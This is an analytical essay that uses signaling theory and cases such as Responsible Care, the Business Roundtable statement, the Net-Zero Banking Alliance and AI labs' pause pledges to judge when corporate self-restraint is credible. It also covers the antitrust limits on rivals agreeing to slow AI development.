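Outsiders cannot see what Anthropic's delay cost. Most corporate promises are hard to judge for the same reason, because a company that does not care about harm can claim to care as easily as one that does. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) examines this problem in hiring, where an employer cannot see how productive an applicant will be.

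In Spence's example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2. Schooling doesn't change what they produce, but a unit of it costs the less productive workers 1 and the more productive workers, who find it easier, 0.5. Suppose employers pay 2 to anyone with 1.5 units of schooling and 1 to everyone else. The more productive workers get the schooling because it costs them 0.75 and raises their pay by 1, while the less productive workers skip it because it would cost them 1.5. Employers learn from schooling only because it costs the two kinds of worker different amounts. If employers ask for very little schooling, everybody gets it and employers learn nothing.

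A promise can show that a company is sincere if breaking it is costly enough. Suppose the goodwill from a promise is worth 40, and keeping the promise costs a sincere company 20 and an insincere one 60. If a court or regulator enforces the promise, the sincere company gains 20 by making it and the insincere one would lose 20, so only the sincere company promises and the public can trust it. If breaking the promise costs nothing, the insincere company also makes it, then breaks it and keeps the whole 40, so the public cannot tell the two apart.

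If the public notices and discounts such promises by half, goodwill falls to 20. The sincere company, which pays 20 to keep its word, then gains nothing, while the insincere one still gains 20. Cheap pledges can therefore discourage the companies that would have kept theirs.

Keeping a promise may cost a sincere company less because it has prepared, for instance by developing a substitute. Or a sincere and an insincere company might both lose 60 in profit, but the sincere one's managers value ending the harm at 40, which leaves a net cost of 20. A large sacrifice does not by itself show sincerity. If goodwill were worth 70, the insincere company would make even an enforced promise, because it would still come out 10 ahead.

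### Five tests

Outsiders can't observe these costs directly, but five features of a promise help in estimating them. The first is whether the company gives up money at once, since an insincere company can hope to drop a promise before it has to pay for it. The second is whether the company commits to a dated act that outsiders can check. The third, for a conditional pledge, is what triggers it. The fourth is how hard the decision is to reverse, because a company that can resume sales next month has risked only a month's profit. The fifth is whether the product was already in decline, which makes it less costly to give up. Walmart gave declining demand as its reason for dropping assault-style rifles.

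The table applies the tests to what outsiders could know when each company acted. Some of the entries are debatable.

| Case | Money given up at once | Dated and checkable | No trigger, or an outsider judges it | Hard to reverse | Product not in decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DuPont's CFC pledge, 1975 | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| 3M leaves PFOS, 2000 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
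| Google stops censoring search, 2010 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Cigarette advertising code, 1964 | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |
| Drug makers' code, 2002 | No | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| CVS drops tobacco, 2014 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| Dick's drops rifles, 2018 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Unclear |
| Sullivan Principles, 1977 | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | Unclear |
| GM leaves South Africa, 1986 | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
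| Google's promise on weapons, 2018 | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| Anthropic's delay, 2026 | Unclear | No | No | No | Yes |

The tests give mixed results for CVS. It gave up money as soon as it stopped selling cigarettes, and any customer could check that they were gone. But Americans had been smoking less for decades, and CVS expected the decision to bring in other business. Suppose a company gives up $60 million and expects to get $50 million back from new customers. Its net cost is $10 million, which an insincere company would gladly accept for goodwill worth $40 million. The public sees the $60 million and may think the company has shown more sincerity than it has. The decision is equally useful to smokers whether or not the company is sincere.

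3M and Google do about equally well in the table, but Google's decision is better evidence of sincerity because staying would have served its commercial interest. Pressure from the EPA and the risk of lawsuits might have led even a company indifferent to harm to do what 3M did, and none of the five tests measures such pressure.

An inexpensive act can also be evidence of a sincere commitment. Dick's lost little money by destroying its unsold rifles, but doing so angered gun owners, whom an insincere company would have tried to keep as customers.

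### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry is a good place to test cheap pledges because its factories must report their pollution. In 1989, the industry's trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted a voluntary code called Responsible Care, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Polls had found that the public blamed the whole industry for such disasters. All members had to sign up to ten principles and more than 100 management practices, but they set their own targets and assessed their own progress.

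King and Lenox's *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000) used pollution reports from 1987 to 1996 for 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. It weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol. It then scored each factory by how far its emissions were above or below the estimated normal amount for a factory of its size and branch of the industry.

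Large companies, well-known companies, and companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to join. Members then reduced their pollution, relative to similar factories, more slowly than non-members did. When King and Lenox compared each company only with its own record, this gap was no longer statistically significant, but they found no sign that membership helped. The association had not expelled any member for failing to follow the code.

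The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, but members did not. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have helped by drawing attention to the companies outside it. They also warn that members might have reported their emissions more accurately, which would make them look dirtier. Their models explained little of the variation between companies, so the study is stronger evidence that the code brought no large improvement among members than that it made them worse.

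Polluters had clear reasons to join. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, points out that the consequences of failing to self-regulate often fall on the whole industry, so an individual company can leave the effort to others. When outsiders cannot tell members apart, the worst performer gets the same credit for membership as the best.

### The Business Roundtable's 2019 statement

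On 19 August 2019 the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, published a statement that companies should serve customers, employees, suppliers and communities as well as shareholders. It had 181 signatures. Unlike Responsible Care, it set no measurable standards of conduct.

In *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022) studied the 128 American public companies that signed the Business Roundtable's 2019 statement on corporate purpose. They searched more than 600 corporate documents for signs that the companies had changed their priorities over two years. At the end of that period, most of the companies' governance guidelines still put shareholders first. Directors' pay was still tied to the share price, and the study found no case where it was tied to the interests of workers or communities.

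Shareholders also submitted more than 40 proposals about how signatories were carrying out the statement. All 26 companies that received proposals opposed them, and most said that signing had not required any change. They had a legal reason to say so, because American securities rules let a company exclude a proposal it has already substantially carried out, but none of the 26 accepted that it had anything left to do.

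The Business Roundtable says the best chief executives had long been running their companies in line with its statement and signed partly to challenge themselves to do more. If so, we would expect little change after they signed, but the statement could still help outsiders identify the better companies, just as schooling in Spence's model identifies more productive workers without making them more productive.

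Dammann and Lawrence (2024), in *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values*, argue that signing a pledge is riskier for a dishonest company, because it is more likely to break the pledge and be publicly shamed. They tested this and found that signatories were slightly more likely than other public companies to end their business in Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Signatories also had better ratings for how they treated employees, communities and the environment, and their ratings on employees and communities improved more in later years.

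The Russian exits are better evidence because they were costly and came almost three years later, but the difference was small. *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?* (Raghunandan and Rajgopal, 2023) found no evidence that signatories practised what they had signed. Ratings are also a doubtful measure, because a company may improve its rating simply by making a promise, as the banks did.

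### The Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In April 2021 the United Nations Environment Programme's finance initiative launched the Net-Zero Banking Alliance. Its members promised to cut the emissions linked to their lending and investment to net zero by 2050, and had 18 months to set targets for 2030 or sooner. At one point the alliance had 146 banks from 44 countries, with about 41% of the world's banking assets, according to BankTrack's *Tracking the Net Zero Banking Alliance*. A bank that failed to report its progress could lose its membership, but it is unclear whether one that reported and missed its targets faced any penalty.

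*Business as Usual* (Sastry, Verner and Marques-Ibanez, 2024) used the European Central Bank's records of individual loans to compare members with other banks. Members did not cut lending to the industries they had targeted any more than other banks did, and a difference larger than 2.6% can be ruled out. They also did not increase lending to renewable power projects any more than other banks. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets or reduce their emissions. Yet the banks' environmental and social ratings rose substantially after they joined. As with Responsible Care, those with the most to gain were more likely to join, since the banks that joined lent more to polluting industries such as mining.

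The study came out in April 2024, before the political climate turned against the alliance. Six of the largest American banks left between late December and early January, just before Donald Trump returned to office, and Canada's six largest followed in January, according to ESG Dive (2025). Japan's three largest banks left too. In April 2025 the remaining members voted to replace their commitment to limit warming to 1.5°C with "well-below 2°C", according to *NZBA waters down ambition amid worsening outlook* (2025) by the campaign group Market Forces. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left that summer.

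On 27 August the alliance paused its work and asked its members whether it should end membership and become a source of guidance, according to UNEP FI (2025). They agreed, and it closed on 3 October. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that some American lawmakers had alleged that membership broke antitrust law, a risk that had also worried the cigarette makers. Fear of legal trouble may explain some departures, but it cannot explain why members had lent no differently from other banks while they belonged.

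Some members said they would carry on without the alliance. Nordea, a Nordic bank, repeated its net-zero target on the day the vote opened. That was still a promise about 2050, but the bank also has interim targets that outsiders can check sooner.

### What share prices can show

Share prices can help when the cost of a restraint is hard to estimate, because investors have money at stake. If a company's shares fall when it announces a restraint, investors probably expect it to reduce profit. But a rise does not prove that the pledge was empty, because investors also take into account goodwill, avoided lawsuits and rules the company may escape. 3M's shares, for example, rose on the day it announced its exit from PFOS.

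In the worked example, a company's share price can rise even when its promise is sincere. If the sincere company loses only 20 in profit because it has a substitute ready, and goodwill brings in 40, its shares should rise by about 20. An insincere company would still lose money by making the same promise. But if both would lose 60 in profit and differ only in how much their managers mind the harm, the sincere company's shares should fall by 20. A price movement therefore shows whether investors expect a decision to be profitable, not whether an insincere company would have made it.

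Other news can also outweigh the effect, as index funds' purchases may have done when Anthropic announced its delay. Dammann and Lawrence found that signatories' shares rose relative to other companies' on the day of the Roundtable statement, but they advise great caution. Shares of similar companies tend to move together. If large companies did well that day for an unrelated reason, the gains of more than a hundred signatories would amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

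### When outsiders enforce a cheap pledge

Defenders of voluntary promises reply that staff, courts and campaigners can penalize a company for breaking its word. Spence's applicants look for work too rarely to build a reputation for honesty, but a company faces the same employees and critics for years. If an insincere company is sure to be caught, a penalty of 50 is enough to deter it from making a pledge that earns it 40. If outsiders notice only half of all broken promises, the expected penalty is 25 and the company still comes out 15 ahead. The penalty would then have to exceed 80 to deter it.

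Google's promise on weapons had some effect, since Google cited its principles when it dropped out of bidding for the Pentagon's cloud contract. Campaigners need a specific promise to point to, as three senators did when they reminded DuPont of its 1975 pledge. The Business Roundtable's statement gave them less to point to. Fortune (2020) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren challenged the signatories to support her bill on corporate duties, and that the Roundtable had not commented on the bill.

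Courts mainly help enforce specific promises, because American judges generally treat vague statements of good intentions as puffery, which investors cannot sue over. Regulators can go further, as the inspector general did when she made the drug makers' code a benchmark for investigating fraud.

Outside pressure can also push companies to abandon a pledge. Climate campaigners were checking each bank's record against its commitments while American politicians attacked the same banks for making them, and the largest American banks left.

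Responsible Care is a more encouraging example. The chemical industry said in 2002 that it had replaced the programme's old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme verified by outsiders, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*. King later wrote in *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) that a federal report had credited his and Lenox's research with directly helping to improve Responsible Care. He thinks voluntary codes work best when campaigners or the threat of regulation make members comply and someone impartial checks their conduct.

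## When restraint lasted and when it needed a law that bound rivals

A promise that looks costly can still fail, and one that costs little can last if a law later supports it. The table sorts twenty restraints by outcome. "Held alone" also includes one group, the eight companies that gave up PFOA, because no law bound their rivals at the time.

| Outcome | Restraint | Revenue given up | Leakage | Rule that bound rivals |
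|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held alone | SC Johnson, CFC sprays, 1975 | Unknown | Unknown | US 1978, most of Europe later |
| Held alone | 3M, PFOS, 2000 | 2% | Low in the US, unmeasured abroad | Treaty, 2009 (not the US) |
| Held alone | Eight companies, PFOA, 2006 | Unknown | Some abroad, unmeasured | Treaty, 2019 (not the US) |
| Held alone | Google, censored search in China, 2010 | About 1.3% | Close to 100% | None |
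| Held alone | CVS, tobacco, 2014 | 1.5% | Probably high | Some states and cities |
| Held alone | Dick's, rifles, 2018 | About 2% to 4% | Probably high | Some states |
| Held once law bound rivals | DuPont, CFCs, 1988 | 2% | Limited by the treaty | 1996 |
| Held once law bound rivals | Cigarette makers, broadcast advertising, 1969 | Unknown | Money moved to other media | 1971 |
| Held once law bound rivals | Drug makers, small gifts, 2002 | Unknown | Unknown | Kickback law, already in force |
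| Held once law bound rivals | Sullivan Principles, 1977 | Unknown | Not applicable | 1985–86, American rivals only |
| Collapsed | Cigarette advertising code, 1964 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Collapsed | Polaroid, South African government sales, 1971 | Small | Through its own distributor | None |
| Collapsed | Drug makers, paid speaking, 2002 | Unknown | Unknown | Kickback law, already in force |
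| Collapsed | Dick's, rifles, 2012 | Unknown | Partly to its own second chain | Some states |
| Collapsed | Google, weapons, 2018 | About 0.2% | Close to 100% | None |
| Collapsed | Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021 | None measured | Not applicable | None |
| Collapsed | Anthropic, pledge to pause, 2023 | None | Not applicable | None |
| Still running | 3M, all PFAS, 2022 | $1.3 billion a year | Unknown | None on all PFAS |
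| Still running | Anthropic, training delay and 14-day rule, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None |
| Still running | OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | None |

Some entries, such as Dick's first withdrawal of the rifles, are matters of judgement. GM's exit from South Africa and Walmart's decision to stop selling rifles are missing because the companies said those businesses were doing badly. Responsible Care and the Business Roundtable's statement are missing because neither set a clear limit that a company could break.

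### Five explanations

No company that kept its restraint without a law binding its rivals is known to have given up more than about 4% of its revenue. But a small cost does not guarantee that a promise will last, since Google's promise on weapons cost about 0.2% of revenue at first and Google still abandoned it. A small cost may instead be what makes a company willing to promise, because no company in the table gave up most of its business.

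Having a replacement helped several companies. SC Johnson had other propellants, 3M had a reformulated Scotchgard, and CVS had its health services. Google had nothing to offer mainland Chinese users in place of its search engine, but its restraint still held. DuPont's history suggests that a replacement affects when a company stops more than whether it keeps its word afterwards.

Secure control gave the family that owned SC Johnson, Google's founders and the Stack family at Dick's the freedom to ignore other shareholders. But restraint also held at 3M and CVS, which had no controlling owner, and Google dropped its promise on weapons while its founders still held most of the votes. Market dominance also helped. 3M made most of the world's PFOS, so no American rival was ready to replace it.

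Most of the restraints that lasted without a law binding rivals were easy to check, since anyone could look for cigarettes at CVS or type a banned query into google.cn. Five of the seven that collapsed were hard to check. Polaroid's distributor supplied the South African government in secret, and Anthropic itself ran the tests that would have triggered its pause. The drug makers' rules on pens, which anyone could check, outlasted their rules on paid speaking, although the same kickback law covered both. A law that binds rivals therefore does little if nobody can see who is breaking it.

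A restraint could last without rivals joining in. Baidu, Walgreens and Bass Pro all continued what their competitors had stopped doing. But Google in 2025 and Anthropic in 2026 both gave competition as a reason for dropping a promise. Those promises limited a technology on which each company's future depended, whereas CVS could remain a pharmacy even if it lost every customer who smoked. Twenty cases are too few to separate five overlapping explanations, but visibility fits the cases best.

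### Whether the harm fell

A company can keep its promise without reducing the harm. Google has kept its promise on search since 2010, yet people in mainland China still use censored search engines. The cigarette makers stayed off television, and Americans smoked a record number of cigarettes the following year. CVS probably reduced smoking only a little.

3M's exit from PFOS had a much larger effect than Google's exit from China, with the average PFOS level in Americans' blood falling by 86%. This was mainly because Baidu could serve Google's users at once, while 3M's rivals were less able to replace its supply.

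A promise can also do some good before a company drops it. Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards for Claude Opus 4 under the policy whose pause rule it later dropped, so the policy was not a complete failure. Google's exit also had mixed results, because of the leakage.

### Whether restraint or law came first

Some restraints helped produce laws. American spray makers had mostly stopped using CFCs by the time federal agencies banned them in aerosols, which made the ban easier to impose. Congress wrote a labour code much like the Sullivan Principles into its 1986 sanctions against South Africa, and California made the drug makers' code compulsory.

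Other companies restrained themselves because a law seemed likely. Five months after the FCC proposed banning cigarette advertising from television, the cigarette makers offered to stop advertising there. 3M acted while the EPA was pressing it, and DuPont supported a treaty when it expected stricter American rules. These companies might have done much less without the threat, so their promises are weak evidence of what a company will do when no law is likely.

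Restraint can also delay a law. The 1964 cigarette code gave members of Congress a reason to stop the FTC for four years from requiring warnings in advertisements.

Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explain this kind of delay in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. In their theory, campaigners have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so companies can discourage them by offering part of what the law would achieve. Suppose a law would bring the public a benefit worth 100 and organising to win it would cost 30, leaving a net gain of 70. If companies voluntarily provide 71, campaigners do better not to campaign. The public is slightly better off than with the law once the cost of campaigning is counted, and the companies avoid stricter rules.

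The companies can offer less when campaigning is harder. If campaigning costs 60, a voluntary measure worth 41 is enough to forestall the law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett found some support for the theory in American data on toxic emissions. Emissions fell faster in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, presumably because companies there had more reason to fear a law.

The result benefits the public only if companies deliver what they offer. If campaigners expect 71 and receive 5, they have given up a law worth much more than that. The cigarette code was closer to this case, since its screening let most advertising campaigns through.

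The voluntary White House accord of September 2026 could help or hinder a law. AI Central, a commentary site, notes that the text is 308 words long, names no auditors, sets no deadlines, and has weaker terms than the signatories had publicly demanded. It also suggests that the measures may later belong in law. The accord would then serve as a first draft, but politicians who oppose a law can also cite it as a reason not to pass one.

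### Bootleggers, Baptists and the charge of regulatory capture

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle gave the name "bootleggers and Baptists" to an alliance that often supports new rules. American Baptists thought drinking was wrong and argued publicly for laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, gained customers from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close.

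Maxwell and Briscoe call the alliance between DuPont and environmental groups a coalition of "the green and the greedy". They count the large chemical companies as joint winners from the Montreal Protocol and small producers, especially in developing countries, as the main losers. The treaty nevertheless ended most CFC production. When a company profits from a rule, that is a reason to read the rule carefully, but the rule may still reduce harm.

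In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, similarly accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy" and blamed it for state laws that hurt startups (Pietsch 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture usually means that an agency has come to serve the industry it regulates. But according to Kahn, Sacks means that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that it can meet easily and smaller competitors cannot.

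That can happen when a rule costs every company the same. A $20 million annual audit would take 0.1% of revenue from a company with $20 billion in revenue and 20% from one with $100 million. Amodei answered a week later with *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (2025). His main point on startups was that SB 53, the California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempts developers with yearly revenue below $500 million. This is a good reply about startups, but it does not cover a rival large enough to fall under the law and still much smaller than Anthropic.

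In a September 2026 post, David Sacks told Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down if they thought they should, because "You guys are the frontier" (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026). He argued that they needed no permission, that customers already wanted more reliable models, and that asking for an antitrust exemption was an attempt to form a cartel.

He is right that either company may lawfully slow down by itself. But Google, Meta and xAI would be free to catch up, and advanced models are nearly all of Anthropic's business, whereas the companies in the table that stopped alone gave up a small part of theirs. His charge is weaker against Amodei's proposal that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for AI research, because that rule would bind the leaders first. It better fits Anthropic's October draft bill, which would have overridden some state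 rules.

### Why rivals cannot simply agree to stop

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between companies that unreasonably restrain trade. *Artificial intelligence pacing* agreements, in which AI companies promise one another to slow down, may violate it, because a plain agreement between competitors to produce less is illegal per se, meaning illegal whatever its effects. For agreements that support a legitimate joint project, courts apply the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. According to the law firm Holland & Knight, wording matters. A promise to "collectively slow capability development" would look much worse to a court than joint safety research by companies that set their own timetables.

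Safety is a weak defence for such an agreement. An engineering society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected that argument because judges applying the Sherman Act ask how an agreement affects competition, not whether competition is good for the public.

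Lawyers disagree about how far antitrust law limits agreements between rivals to hold back. David Lawrence, a former policy director in the Justice Department's antitrust division, argues that agreements to prevent a catastrophe increase output and help competition, according to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks AI companies have created a problem for themselves by talking about slowing down instead of shared safety protocols. Antitrust law can also punish companies for agreeing to do too little. The European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because they had worked together on cleaner engines and agreed not to do better than the law required.

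Companies can legally lobby together for a law, even one that would hurt their competitors, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that the Sherman Act does not cover joint petitions to the government. That helps explain why cigarette makers asked Congress for antitrust protection when they offered to stop advertising on television.

Some cooperation carries less antitrust risk. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research under the rule of reason, and it limits damages for companies that notify the government. But it mostly excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, so it would do little for a joint pause. In 2014 the antitrust agencies said that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* says that statement is a useful model for sharing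 AI vulnerabilities but probably does not cover the pace of development or the timing of releases.

Companies have also lost one source of guidance on cooperating with rivals. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their 2000 guidelines in December 2024 and asked for views on a replacement in February 2026, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*. The guidelines treated cooperation as unlikely to cause harm if the partners held less than 20% of the market. They also presumed that joint research was lawful if at least three comparable independent efforts remained, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) recounts. The research rule would not have helped an agreement among all the leading laboratories, because no comparable independent effort would remain.

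Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation. He proposes clearer guidance and laws modelled on existing protections for joint research and information sharing. The forms of cooperation he lists range from testing one another's models, which OpenAI and Anthropic tried in 2025, to the legally much riskier step of agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold.

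### The exemption that AI companies asked for

Amodei asked the government in September 2026 for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. OpenAI did not think the companies needed one to talk. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks. But Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown.

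Officials were unenthusiastic. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that companies asking for regulation and an exemption together wanted "barriers to entry". Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work and offered to meet with any laboratory. The department was reportedly considering new guidance. It can also tell companies, in a business-review letter, whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. Private parties can still sue, however, and collect three times their losses if they win.

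The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) put the question to a panel of antitrust specialists. Most opposed an antitrust exemption, but many wanted guidance. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would soon make Congress's rules obsolete.

Companies that agree to slow down together risk private lawsuits. On 18 September, six days after Amodei called for the industry to slow down, four subscribers to AI services sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to do so. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down on its own. Their case relies heavily on the executives' public replies to Amodei. Public approval of an idea is weak evidence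 of an agreement, particularly when Google was releasing models faster that autumn. Even so, a company's lawyers would have good reason to advise against discussing release dates with a rival.

A company can legally restrain itself on its own, but doing so is expensive. An agreement among rivals to show the same restraint would cost each company less but may be illegal. A law that binds every company avoids both problems, but Congress has to pass it.

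### What these cases cannot show

The twenty cases are famous and mostly American. A company that quietly decided not to launch a harmful product leaves little trace, as does a small firm that made a promise and dropped it a year later. Restraint could therefore be more common than it appears from the table, or it could fail more often.

The choice of cases also affects the finding about small costs, because a company that ruined itself by giving up its main product would probably not survive to be praised for it. Nobody can observe what DuPont would have done without a treaty, so "held once law bound rivals" describes the order of events and does not prove that the law was necessary.

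### How AI differs

AI progress is easier to hide than sales of cigarettes or rifles, because a company can train a model in its own data centres for months before outsiders learn that it exists. Evaluators embedded in the company could reduce that problem, and the company can admit them without making any agreement with its rivals. They would need to see its computing records to check a promise not to train a model, because they could not check it by looking at what the company sells.

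The leading AI companies also work under different governments, so an American law would not bind Chinese laboratories. By contrast, fewer than half a dozen large producers dominated the CFC business, and the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* quotes *China Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper, which compared Amodei's proposal to a club that wrote its membership rules before announcing the guest list. Amodei's plan ends with global coordination, but it begins with companies in democracies and aims to preserve their lead, which gives China little reason to join.

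DuPont could sell more expensive chemicals in place of CFCs. An AI company that delays its next model has no such substitute, though it can keep selling its existing models and may win customers who value reliability. Maxwell and Briscoe warned that climate change would be harder to solve than ozone loss because the costs would fall on a few industries and the benefits would be spread widely. Slowing AI resembles the climate case in that a few companies and their investors would bear most of the immediate cost.
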